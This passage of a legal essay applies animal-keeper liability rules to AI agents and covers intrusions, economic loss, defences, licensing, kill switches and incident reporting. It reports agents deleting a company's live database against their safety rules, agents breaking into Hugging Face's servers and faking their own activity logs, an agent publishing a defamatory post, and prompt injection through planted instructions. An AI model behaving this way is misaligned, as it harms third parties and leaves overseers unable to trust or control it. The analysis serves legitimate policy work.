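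Those risks can include serious injury. In *Coble v. Taylor* (FindLaw), a 2016 Missouri case, a bull crossed a boundary fence and got in among the heifers of a neighbour, Ronald Coble. The heifers were too young to calve safely. Coble was herding the bull home on a quad bike when it charged, overturned the bike and pinned him under it. The appeal court upheld an award of $1.17 million, after a deduction for the Cobles' share of the fault. It relied partly on the Restatement (Second), which says that people can be expected to try to drive out an intruding animal and that the animal can be expected to resist.

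By the same reasoning, the operator of an intruding agent could be liable for further damage it does while engineers try to shut it out. In England, Coble could not have recovered for his injuries under section 4, which covers only damage to land or property and the expenses of keeping the animals.

### An agent in another company's computers

The livestock rule is attractive for an agent that enters another company's computers because the claimant does not have to prove that the agent is dangerous or that its keeper knew about a fault. The claimant may be able to prove the entry and the damage from its own records, whereas the developer or operator holds most of the evidence about the model's abilities or earlier misconduct.

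The rule would also continue to apply if AI agents became common, whereas the rule for wild animals might not. Cattle have been common and useful for centuries, and farmers still have to pay when their animals stray.

Another justification for strict liability, from a comment in the Restatement (Third), is that a cow that damages a neighbour's property is "the only active entity" involved. Simons rejects this kind of argument because victims can often take precautions too. That objection is even stronger for computers, since a company may have left a known security flaw unrepaired. A better justification, according to Simons, is that some activities impose risks on people who neither impose risks in return nor share the benefits. This applies when an operator profits from an agent that puts a stranger's network at risk.

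The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an intrusion. Land has a boundary, but a company's computers may hold public web pages alongside customer accounts and private files. A website's terms may forbid automated access even to pages that anyone can open. If breaking those terms counted as straying, operators could be strictly liable for agents that had only read public pages.

American and English law have differed on whether landowners must fence out other people's animals. In 1808, the Missouri Territory required landowners to fence out grazing animals, because most of the land was open. As the country became more settled, many states instead required the animals' owners to fence them in. An Illinois statute takes the older approach. According to the state's jury instructions on *Animals*, owners are strictly liable if their animals break into an enclosure with a "good and sufficient"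 fence. In England, under section 5(6) of the Animals Act, a victim is not at fault merely because a fence would have prevented the damage.

For computers, the best rule is probably between the two. The victim should have to show that the agent got past some access control, such as a password, because the control marks the boundary, but should not have to show that the control was good. A company that left its database open to the whole internet would have to sue for negligence instead.

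Exceptions for highways would also cause problems if applied to AI agents. The livestock rule in section 21 does not cover accidents on a highway, and under section 5(5) of the Animals Act, keepers are not liable under section 4 if their livestock strayed from a highway where it was lawfully present. *Animals* explains that people who own property beside a road are presumed to accept the risks of being there. Because agents usually reach other companies' networks through the public internet, an operator could argue that its agent had strayed from a highway. The section 5(5) exception would then excuse almost every break-in, so a legislature should not copy it.

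With those changes, the livestock rule is the closest match among the animal rules for an agent that breaks into someone else's system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It does not cover harm an agent does without intruding, such as deleting email from a mailbox its user had asked it to tidy.

### Physical damage and economic loss

The livestock rule and the rules for dangerous animals share a larger gap, which is financial loss without injury or damage. The American rules cover "physical harm". The English Act covers injury and damage to property, but according to *Animals*, loss without damage does not count under section 4. The chapter gives the example of a farmer who loses money because a disease order stops him moving his cattle, although none has to be destroyed.

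Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Claimants normally cannot recover it in negligence, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd* (2024). Lorna Armstead was driving a hired Mini when a careless van driver hit it, and her contract required her to pay the hire company £1,560 for the time the car was off the road. She could recover that sum because it followed from damage to a car in her possession. She normally could not have recovered a day's lost pay if the van had only blocked the road and kept her from work.

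The harm must be of a kind the rules cover, even when something dangerous has escaped. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), as summarised by e-lawresources, a virus escaped from the institute's premises and made cattle unsaleable. An auctioneer sued for the profit he would have made from selling them. He lost both in negligence and under *Rylands v Fletcher*, the strict liability rule that came from a case about a mill owner's burst reservoir.

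A similar outbreak in 2007 shows which kinds of harm the rules cover. Foot-and-mouth disease spread from a laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey, allegedly because the virus had escaped through faulty drains. Fourteen livestock farmers sued, and officials had ordered the slaughter of animals belonging to seven of them. The two organisations running the site paid those seven in full without admitting liability, according to *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009), a later High Court ruling on legal costs.

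The judge dismissed the claims of the other seven, who still had their animals but had lost money because of restrictions on moving and exporting them. According to the legal database InforMEA, the rule against such claims is meant to avoid unlimited liability to an indefinite number of people. Some of the losses were arguably physical, such as animals growing too fat while they waited for sale, but the judge held that these were too indirect. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) notes that the limits apply whether the claim is in negligence, nuisance or *Rylands v Fletcher*. Even if a court imposes strict liability on an AI agent's keeper, the victim's claim may therefore still fail because the rules don't cover that kind of loss.

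The usual harms done by AI agents fit these rules badly:

| Harm | Would the animal rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| Deleted data | Doubtful. The victim could argue that deletion alters the disk, but the disk usually still works and may belong to a hosting company |
| Stolen money | Usually not, because a payment from a bank account damages nothing physical |
| False statements | No. Defamation law has its own rules |
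| Business interruption | Only if it follows from injury or physical damage that the rules cover |

The problem extends beyond animal law. Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional observed in 2025 that software developers are generally hard to sue because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world. This limit would make an animal-style rule much less useful for AI agents, since few of the harms they do online involve physical damage.

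### What a legislature would have to add

A legislature that adapted the Animals Act would have to widen its definition of damage and, for the livestock rule, extend "land" to include computer systems. The new definition should cover:

- the cost of restoring data that an agent deletes, alters or locks, and of investigating what it did
- money and digital assets that it transfers without authority
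- income that a business loses because the agent interfered with its own data, accounts or systems

Limiting the last item to a business's own data, accounts and systems would address the worry about unlimited claims. Suppose an agent wipes a hosting company's disks and takes a thousand online shops offline for a week. The hosting company and the shops that lost data could claim. The shops' suppliers could not claim for lost orders, just as the auctioneer could not claim for lost sales.

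False statements are better left to defamation law, which already sets out when a person must pay for damaging someone's reputation. The blog post attacking the Matplotlib volunteer would be left to defamation law for this reason.

One objection to the wider definition is that victims of AI agents would be better off than other victims. If a careless builder cuts an electricity company's cable and a factory has to close for the day, the factory usually cannot recover its lost profit unless the power cut also damages its property. Under the wider definition, a factory could recover its lost profit from an agent's operator even if the operator had not been careless. The difference is defensible if the agent interfered with the factory's own data or systems, which is much closer to damaging its machinery than to cutting someone else's cable. It would be hard to defend if the agent had only disrupted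 the electricity company.

### When the loss falls on the keeper

Even a wider definition of damage would not have let PocketOS recover its own loss under an ordinary animal rule. PocketOS was the agent's keeper, because it had deployed the agent and given it the task. Animal liability makes keepers compensate other people, so a farmer whose bull wrecks his own barn cannot use the rule to claim compensation from somebody else.

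An exception might apply if the agent had a second keeper, since *Animals* notes that one keeper of an animal can be liable to another. If the model was running on Anthropic's servers, PocketOS could argue that Anthropic was also a keeper. PocketOS would still have to overcome any contract terms, and Hyperdimensional points out that software companies usually use these to disclaim liability.

Crane's complaints are closer to claims about defective products and services. Crane says Cursor's advertised safeguards failed, Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting the data, and a token created to manage web addresses had authority over everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but accepts that its process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that customers would have 48 hours to undo deletions made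 through its programming interface, as they already had for deletions made on its dashboard.

PocketOS's customers, by contrast, were not the agent's keepers. The morning after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The latest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, so most of the lasting loss was probably wasted time and lost business.

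Under the existing animal rules, the rental firms would probably recover nothing, because their loss was economic. They might have a claim under their contracts with PocketOS. Under the wider definition, they could also claim from PocketOS as keeper if the agent belonged to the wild class, because the agent had deleted their records. A traveller who missed a meeting while a rental firm searched for his booking could not make this claim, because the agent had not interfered with his data, accounts or systems.

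## Testing the keeper's excuses

A keeper whose animal has done harm covered by the rules can pay less, or nothing, by proving a defence. The established defences mostly concern what the victim did, but operators of AI agents are more likely to blame an outsider who tampered with the agent, or the agent itself.

### The victim's own fault

Under section 5(1) of the Animals Act 1971, a keeper is not liable for damage "due wholly to the fault of the person suffering it". *Animals* gives the example of a man who kicked a police dog and provoked it into biting him.

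The defence fails if the keeper was also at fault. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), a horse bolted with an experienced rider who had cantered off using a bitless bridle without testing it properly. The trial judge blamed her entirely. Mulheron explains that the Court of Appeal disagreed because the horse's keeper was just as experienced and could have insisted on a trial canter in an enclosed space.

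A keeper who has done nothing wrong is in a better position. In *Jones v Baldwin* (2010), a rider at a competition came too close behind an agitated horse, which kicked him and broke his leg. The court held that the rider was wholly at fault, so the horse's owner paid nothing.

That decision could make it harder for victims of AI agents to recover damages. An operator that had taken every precaution could argue that the company whose network its agent entered was solely at fault for not fixing a known flaw. But unlike the rider, who went up to the horse, the company did not approach the agent. A statute on AI agents should keep the complete defence for cases where people provoke an agent, and treat poor security only as a reason to reduce damages.

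### Acceptance of the risk

Section 5(2) protects a keeper from a claim under section 2 by someone who voluntarily accepted the risk. The victim must have fully appreciated the risk and exposed himself to it.

In *Freeman v Higher Park Farm* (2008), a woman who had been riding for nearly 40 years asked a riding centre for an exciting horse. Staff told her that the horse, Patty, sometimes bucked when starting to canter. After Patty bucked, the rider said she wanted to continue. She fell when Patty bucked again, and she lost her claim. By contrast, the defence failed in *Flack v Hudson* (2001), where the owner knew that her horse was afraid of farm machinery but had not told the rider, who died of her injuries.

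A user who sees an agent delete the wrong files and tells it to carry on is like Patty's rider. A user who only accepted terms saying that the agent may make mistakes is closer to the rider in *Flack*, unless the terms clearly described the fault that caused the harm. A company does not accept the risk of break-ins by strangers' agents just by connecting to the internet, but a researcher who sets up a decoy network to attract such agents probably does.

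Section 6(5) gives extra protection to a keeper's employees, who are not treated as voluntarily accepting the risks that come with their job. *Animals* describes a zoo that encouraged its staff to bond with the tigers, which meant regularly entering the cage. A tiger killed one employee, and his dependants could recover damages. The same rule would stop a company from arguing that its staff had voluntarily accepted the risks of an AI agent it required them to use.

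### Trespassers

Section 5(3) gives a keeper a defence when an animal injures a trespasser on the premises where it lives. If the animal was there to protect people or property, the keeper must show that keeping it there for that purpose was not unreasonable.

In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), the owner of a scrapyard let an untrained Alsatian loose there to deter intruders. Mrs Cummings, who worked next door, went into the yard one night and the dog seriously injured her. She knew about the dog and was afraid of it, and the gates had a large warning notice. The Court of Appeal held that the conditions for strict liability were met but that the owner had two defences: it was reasonable to keep a fierce dog to protect old cars in a locked yard, and Mrs Cummings had accepted the risk by going in.

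A company can use an AI agent as a guard dog for its network. If the agent locks a hacker out and destroys the files he was working on there, a similar defence should protect the company. The defence should not apply if the agent follows the hacker back to the computer the attack came from and wipes it, because that computer is not on the company's premises. Its owner may also be innocent, since hackers often work through other people's machines.

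### Shared fault

Most careless victims should lose only part of their damages. Dividing blame between a careless victim and a keeper who did nothing wrong is awkward, so section 10 of the Act treats the damage as the keeper's fault, which lets a court apply the ordinary statute on contributory negligence. In the United States, section 25 of the Restatement (Third), which Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces, reduces a claimant's damages according to their share of responsibility if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

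If an AI agent guesses an easy password and does £200,000 of damage to a hospital's records, a court that held the hospital 25 percent responsible would award it £150,000. The reduction should depend on what the victim could reasonably have done. A court should reduce the award more for a bank that ignored a warning about a flaw for six months than for a village sports club that had never heard of the flaw.

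### People who approach the animal for a benefit

American law has a further exception. Under section 24 of the Restatement (Third), strict liability does not protect someone who is harmed as a result of approaching or touching an animal to gain some benefit from it. For example, a vet bitten by a dog while treating it for a fee has to prove that the keeper was negligent.

Many users of AI agents would fall under this exception, because they give an agent tasks to benefit from its work. That is reasonable, since customers, unlike strangers, can compare products and sometimes negotiate terms.

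The exception is harder to apply to the car-rental firms that lost their bookings when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. They benefited from PocketOS's booking software but had not sought contact with the agent. A court should ask whether the victim wanted something from the agent itself. Otherwise, the exception would cover every customer of every business that uses an agent.

### An intruder and an open gate

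The keeper may also blame a third party, as a dog owner did in *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020), decided by South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal. In February 2017, Gerald Cloete, a gardener and refuse collector, was walking down a street in Port Elizabeth when three pit bull crosses attacked him from behind. He lost his left arm. Nobody was home at the dogs' property at the time. Their owner, Christiaan van Meyeren, said that two padlocks had secured the garden gate and that an intruder must have forced it.

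The appeal judges doubted the story of a break-in. Both padlocks were badly rusted, and one was too bent to close. A neighbour had seen the gates shut minutes before the attack, and nobody had seen an intruder. But the trial judge had accepted the story, and Cloete's lawyer argued the appeal on that basis, so the court had to decide whether a break-in would excuse the owner.

South African law allows a claim inherited from Roman law, the *actio de pauperie*, against the owner of a domestic animal. If the animal behaved viciously, in a way people do not expect of its kind, the owner is strictly liable even if he did not know it was dangerous. He has an excuse if a third party provoked the animal.

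In *Lever v Purdy* (1993), the same court recognised another excuse. Lever had gone overseas and left his vicious dog with a man named Cohen. Purdy, who was coming to adjust a television, asked Cohen to lock the dog away. Cohen didn't, and the dog bit Purdy at the gate. Lever did not have to pay, because Cohen was in charge of the dog and had been careless.

Van Meyeren wanted the court to excuse an owner whenever a third party's carelessness allowed the animal to do harm. The court refused because the intruder had neither done anything to the dogs nor taken charge of them. Opening the gate gave them the opportunity to attack but did not make them do it. If Van Meyeren had come home in time to round them up, they would have hurt nobody. His argument amounted to saying that he was not at fault, which is no defence to strict liability.

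Judge Kumleben had put the opposing view in a separate opinion in *Lever*. He accepted that social policy sometimes justifies liability without fault, but thought it went against a basic principle of law. He thought fairness favoured an owner who had taken care to leave his dog with somebody else, because the owner could no longer control the dog and the victim could sue whoever was looking after it. He also mentioned a possible wider excuse, for cases such as a visitor leaving a gate open, but did not decide whether it existed.

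South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal doubted in 2020 that fairness favoured the owner even in *Lever*. Purdy had settled his claim against Cohen without receiving any money. House-sitters often cannot afford to pay for a serious injury, whereas a dog's owner can usually insure against one. An unknown intruder is an even worse defendant. Mukheibir (2021), in *Barking up the Wrong Tree*, adds that several South African writers justify the owner's liability by the risk he creates in keeping the animal. That reasoning is convincing where the victim is a passer-by, who chose neither the dog nor the people around it.

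Keepers have even less protection under English law. Section 5 of the Animals Act has no general defence for interference by third parties. The older common law was also strict. In *Behrens*, the circus had to pay even though someone else's dog had provoked its elephant.

### Planted instructions

Outsiders can mislead an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads while doing its task. The agent treats the instructions as an order and may then send out private files or damage another company's system.

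Under the South African rules, the operator would argue that planting instructions was provocation, because the outsider acted on the agent itself and did not merely open a gate. But provocation excuses an owner only if the animal reacted as any animal would. If well-made agents ignore planted instructions, an agent that obeys them has a fault of its own and its operator should pay. If every agent obeys them, every operator has an excuse, even though every operator could have known about the weakness.

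The English approach avoids this result and is the better one to copy. The operator chose to let the agent read strangers' text while it had access to valuable systems. The outsider is often anonymous, so a claim against him may be worth no more than Purdy's claim against Cohen. If the outsider is identified, the operator can try to recover the money from him.

An AI agent's characteristic danger is the risk that it will take a harmful step nobody asked for. An operator might also argue that the harm falls outside this danger because the outsider asked for it. But nobody with authority over the agent did, and ordinary software does not carry out orders written on a web page it displays.

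### Stolen models

A thief differs from the intruder in *Van Meyeren* because he takes control of the animal. Under the Animals Act, a thief who steals a tiger becomes its keeper, but the owner remains a keeper too, and section 5 has no exception for theft. Applied literally to AI, this rule would make a developer liable for whatever thieves did with a copy of its model, however well the developer had guarded the weights.

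In *Lever*, the court excused Lever because responsibility for his dog had passed to Cohen, whom he had chosen to look after it. The case suggests excusing the developer too, since the thief is in charge of the stolen copy and the developer cannot stop him. But unlike Lever, the developer did not choose the thief or hand responsibility to him.

The Chinese rule for stolen hazardous materials, which excuses an owner who proves a high degree of care, is a fair compromise. The standard should be demanding for powerful models because a stolen model, unlike a stolen tiger, can be copied, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

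### The excuse that the agent acted on its own

An operator with no outsider to blame may say that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada came close to this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not allow applications after travel and refused a refund.

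Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

In the Moffatt decision, "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of what Air Canada's argument about its chatbot implied. A BBC report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) attributes the phrase to the airline itself. The case is also a limited precedent. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a careful company would be liable.

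California has since barred the excuse by statute. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill, AB 316, passed the Assembly's final vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which that defence had succeeded, so the statute was mainly a precaution.

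AB 316 does not impose strict liability. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about AI systems, and the final text allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a case over the Hugging Face break-in, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense, but OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did.

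Those two arguments can be hard to tell apart in a negligence case. In *Whippey v Jones* (2009), a Great Dane bounded into a runner, who fell down a slope and broke his ankle. The owner was not liable, because the dog had never done more than bark at people and the owner had no reason to expect a collision. An AI operator could make the same argument under AB 316, but it might not persuade a jury. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

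Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, rejects the excuse more broadly. He told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions. Zweifel-Keegan concludes in *A view from DC* that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

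Ferguson's argument is strongest when an agent has followed its instructions. PocketOS's agent broke its written safety rules, although Brinsa points out that it never exceeded the access it had. Brinsa also notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law. In 2024, Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr, an AI writing service, just because customers could use it to write fake reviews, so he would probably not hold a developer responsible for every misuse of its model.

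The excuse may still work outside tort law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm identified one gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, applies only if a person accessed a computer intentionally, which is hard to prove if nobody meant the agent to break in.

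Judges in animal cases never excused an owner because the animal had acted of its own accord. They could accept that a dog attacked against its owner's wishes and still make the owner pay, so they did not have to call the animal a tool. Under the *actio de pauperie*, the animal's own vice is part of what makes the owner liable, so an owner who blames the dog helps the claimant. Roman law let owners hand over the animal instead of paying, but that option has fallen out of use. It would do little for the victim of an AI agent, because the operator could surrender one copy and run another.

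A keeper cannot escape liability by arguing that the animal chose to attack, whether it is wild or domestic. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable even if he never wanted it to attack. A dog's keeper may win because the claimant cannot prove that he was negligent or knew the dog was dangerous, but not because the dog made the choice. A court can therefore reject the same excuse from an AI agent's operator without first deciding whether the agent is more like a wild or a domestic animal.

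## What a keeper must do before and after an escape

A victim who cannot rely on strict liability may still win by proving that the keeper was careless. For dangerous animals, legislatures as well as judges define what care means. Statutes impose duties on keepers before they acquire an animal, while they have it and after it escapes. Each duty has a counterpart for AI agents, but only a few of the counterparts are law.

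### A licence, an inspection and insurance

In Great Britain, the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 forbids keeping an animal on the official list without a licence from the local council. The applicant must be at least 18 and must state the species, the number of animals and the premises. Before granting a licence, the council must receive a report from a vet it has authorised to inspect the premises. It must also be satisfied that the applicant is a suitable person and that the housing will prevent an escape.

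The licence names the people who may keep the animal and restricts moving it. It also requires insurance against liability for any damage the animal may cause. Broxbourne Council tells applicants that their policy must be large enough to cover damage by an escaped animal, and that the amount may depend on the species and number of animals. A licence lasts two years, according to East Devon District Council's *Keeping a dangerous wild animal*.

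If a keeper has no licence or breaks its conditions, the council can seize the animal, destroy it and recover the cost, without paying compensation. A keeper who breaks a condition commits an offence unless he proves he took all reasonable precautions, but the 1976 Act gives no such defence to someone who never applied for a licence. Licensed zoos and approved research laboratories fall outside the Act because other laws regulate them.

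The council can use these powers before the animal has hurt anyone. A tort claim, by contrast, normally has to wait for an injury.

### Zanesville

On 18 October 2011, Terry Thompson let about 50 exotic animals out of their cages on his farm near Zanesville, Ohio, and then shot himself. Deputies found open doors and cut cages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio man who freed exotic animals ‘had a plan,’ report suggests* (2012). With sunset approaching, they began shooting the animals. The Associated Press (2011) reported that 48 were shot, including 18 Bengal tigers and 17 lions. Axios' *Zanesville's exotic animal massacre, 10 years later* (2021) puts the number killed at 49. Six animals survived and went to the Columbus Zoo, and no member of the public was hurt.

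The deputies could not rely on tranquillisers, which take time to work and need a dose suited to each animal's size. Many people said the sheriff's quick order to shoot had prevented human deaths.

The Associated Press reported that people had called the authorities many times over the years about animals wandering off the farm. Lion cages often had no roofs, according to sheriff's records described in HeraldNet's *Exotic animals on Ohio farm suffered from neglect*, and officials seemed unable to stop it. Michigan Public's *Exotic animals killed in Ohio puts spotlight on Michigan bill* (2011) explains that Thompson needed no federal permit because he reportedly did not show the animals for money, and that an Ohio regulation on exotic animals had expired.

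Ohio Revised Code's *Report escape of dangerous animals* (2010) required a keeper to report an escape to the police and sheriff within one hour. The keeper at Zanesville could not make the report because he was dead.

Thompson would have been strictly liable if one of his tigers had killed a neighbour, but he was not deterred by that because he did not expect to be alive to face a claim. He and his wife also owed at least $68,000 in unpaid taxes, so a victim might have recovered little. Deputies spent a night shooting tigers in the rain, but nobody had an injury to sue over. Liability did not give anyone the power to inspect the cages or take the animals away beforehand.

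It did not give anyone that power afterwards either. In May 2012, Thompson's widow took five of the surviving animals from the zoo back to the same farm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *5 exotic animals return to eastern Ohio farm* (2012).

### The law Ohio passed afterwards

Ohio's governor signed a law on dangerous wild animals on 5 June 2012. Since 1 January 2014, the Ohio Revised Code's *Dangerous Wild Animals and Restricted Snakes* (2012) has prohibited keeping a dangerous wild animal without a permit, unless an exception applies, such as the one for zoos. Several owners claimed that the law violated their constitutional rights, but a federal court upheld it, according to Court News Ohio's *A Look at Ohio's Exotic Animal Laws*.

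People who already had registered animals could apply to keep them. Ohio Revised Code's *Wildlife shelter permit* requires the applicant to have:

- a microchip in each animal
- two years' experience with the species, or a pass in a written examination
- a plan for an escape, with copies for the sheriff and the local police and fire chiefs
- liability insurance or a surety bond (a financial company's promise to pay valid claims)

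The insurance or bond must cover at least $200,000 for each occurrence if the applicant has up to five animals, $500,000 for six to 15, and $1 million for 16 or more. A collection the size of Thompson's would have needed $1 million in coverage.

Ohio Revised Code's *Escape of animal; notification* requires the keeper of an escaped animal to immediately tell the sheriff, the local police chief and a state office with a 24-hour telephone line. The law also lets officers kill an animal that threatens the public, and requires the keeper to repay the reasonable cost of capturing or killing it.

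Axios reports a consensus that the law has worked. The number of dangerous animals in Ohio has fallen, and the state dealt with only six cases of unregistered exotic animals in 2020. But some owners probably moved their animals to states with weaker rules. The reform also created a response team in each of Ohio's 88 counties, but the state abolished the teams in 2018 because legislators no longer thought they were necessary.

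A permit might not have stopped Thompson from opening the cages, and liability insurers commonly refuse to pay for harm that a policyholder causes deliberately. The permit system would have helped mainly by bringing an inspector to the farm years earlier, when the problem was a lion cage without a roof.

### Approval before deployment

The nearest equivalent of a licence for an AI agent would be official approval before deployment, which neither California nor New York requires. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

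California may go further. In November 2026, a state report recommended that California set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not law, but Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed two bills that could supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

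An inspection's independence matters as much as whether it happens. A council's inspector may enter premises at any reasonable time, and obstructing the inspector is an offence. By contrast, when OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that AI changes too quickly for licensing, so mandatory transparency is the right starting point.

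Rapid change is a good reason to require licences for only a few kinds of agent, and to require a new test when the model or its tools change substantially. It is a weaker reason to have no inspection at all. An agent that pays a retired teacher's bills should not need a licence, just as a spaniel does not. The case for licensing is strongest for a model that can break into well-defended networks, because its first escape could do damage that compensation would not undo.

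### Fences, roads and access to tools

Keepers of ordinary animals need no licence, but they must take reasonable care to control them. The common law used to limit this duty where animals strayed onto roads. Section 8 of the Animals Act 1971 removed that limit, so a farmer can be liable in negligence if their cows wander through a broken gate and cause a crash.

Section 8 makes an allowance for places where people expect to meet loose animals. Someone is not careless merely for putting sheep on common land, a village green or land in an area where fencing is not customary, if he has a right to graze them there. Similarly, an operator should not count as careless just because its agent reads public web pages. The operator does need to have barriers where the agent could reach private files, payments or controls.

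An agent's fence is mainly the limits on its tools and credentials (the passwords and tokens that give it access to other systems). PocketOS's agent got through a gap in this fence when it came across a token with permission to delete the live database.

A careful operator would have given the agent only the access its task required and kept other credentials where it could not find them. The operator would also have separated test data from live data and required a person to approve any deletion that could not be undone.

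Written instructions are a poor substitute for these limits. PocketOS's agent had safety rules and broke them. Telling an agent not to delete anything is like training a dangerous dog to stay in the garden. It reduces the risk, but a careful owner would also build a fence.

Most precautions for AI agents are advisory. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends limiting what agents can do, requiring human approval for important actions, monitoring agents automatically and keeping the ability to shut them down. No general statute in California or New York requires every operator to follow such a list. A court deciding a negligence claim could still use the list as evidence of what a reasonable operator would do, especially if the defendant helped to write it.

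### Supervision

A keeper has to check even a good fence. The operator of the agent that attacked a Matplotlib volunteer left it running for six days after the attack appeared. A dog owner who left his dog loose for six days after learning it had bitten someone would have trouble convincing a court that he had been careful.

How closely a person must watch an agent should depend on how much harm it can do before anyone can react. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so a weekly review of its logs would have come too late. To prevent the deletion, PocketOS needed either a rule that a person approve it beforehand or software that blocked it. A weekly review may be enough for an agent that drafts replies to customers but cannot send them.

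The operator must also keep the logs where the agent cannot change them. According to Mission Local, the agents in the Hugging Face incident faked parts of their own activity logs. An operator who relies on an agent's own account of its work may therefore miss an escape and later lack reliable evidence for a court.

Ohio's old rule gave a keeper one hour to report an escape, starting when he discovered it or "reasonably should have discovered" it, so he could not gain time by rarely checking his cages. Under the same wording, an AI operator could not postpone its deadline by leaving alarms unread.

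### Recapture and a means of stopping the agent

After an escape, an animal's keeper has to recapture it or help someone else do so. The equivalent for an AI agent is a working way to stop it. Besides closing the agent's window, the operator may have to revoke its credentials, cancel its scheduled tasks, and stop any copies or other agents it has started.

The operator should test the stop command before an emergency. At Zanesville, tigers were already loose when the officers learned that tranquillisers would not work in time. An operator who has never tried to stop an agent in the middle of a task may find during an emergency that the command takes effect only after the task finishes, or that it leaves a payment half-completed.

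Ohio's requirement to give the sheriff an escape plan is a good model for AI agents. A hosting company or payment provider could hold a short plan listing whom to call and which accounts to freeze. Someone outside the operator's business could then act if the operator was asleep, was bankrupt or had died, as Thompson had.

Mission Local reports that California's SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual audits. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 includes neither requirement. The November 2026 report recommends that companies have verified shutdown procedures and that the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has said that her state could also require a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A developer's kill switch would not shut down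 copies of openly released models.

### Reporting the escape

California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting serious AI incidents, but these are much narrower than Ohio's rule for animals.

| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's law on dangerous animals | The person who has the animal | Any escape | Immediately | Yes |
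| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as grave harm to health or property | Without undue delay | Yes |

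Under SB 53, property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion. The statute includes intangible property, so harm to data can count, but few single incidents will reach that figure. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

In August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That conclusion is debatable, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit faked logs. If Snow was right, the law's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, because about 700 agents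 attacked another company's servers and their developer did not have to tell the state.

New York's law has a shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the version signed in December 2025 also required a report when a company reasonably believed an incident had occurred, whereas California required one only for a definite incident. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI.

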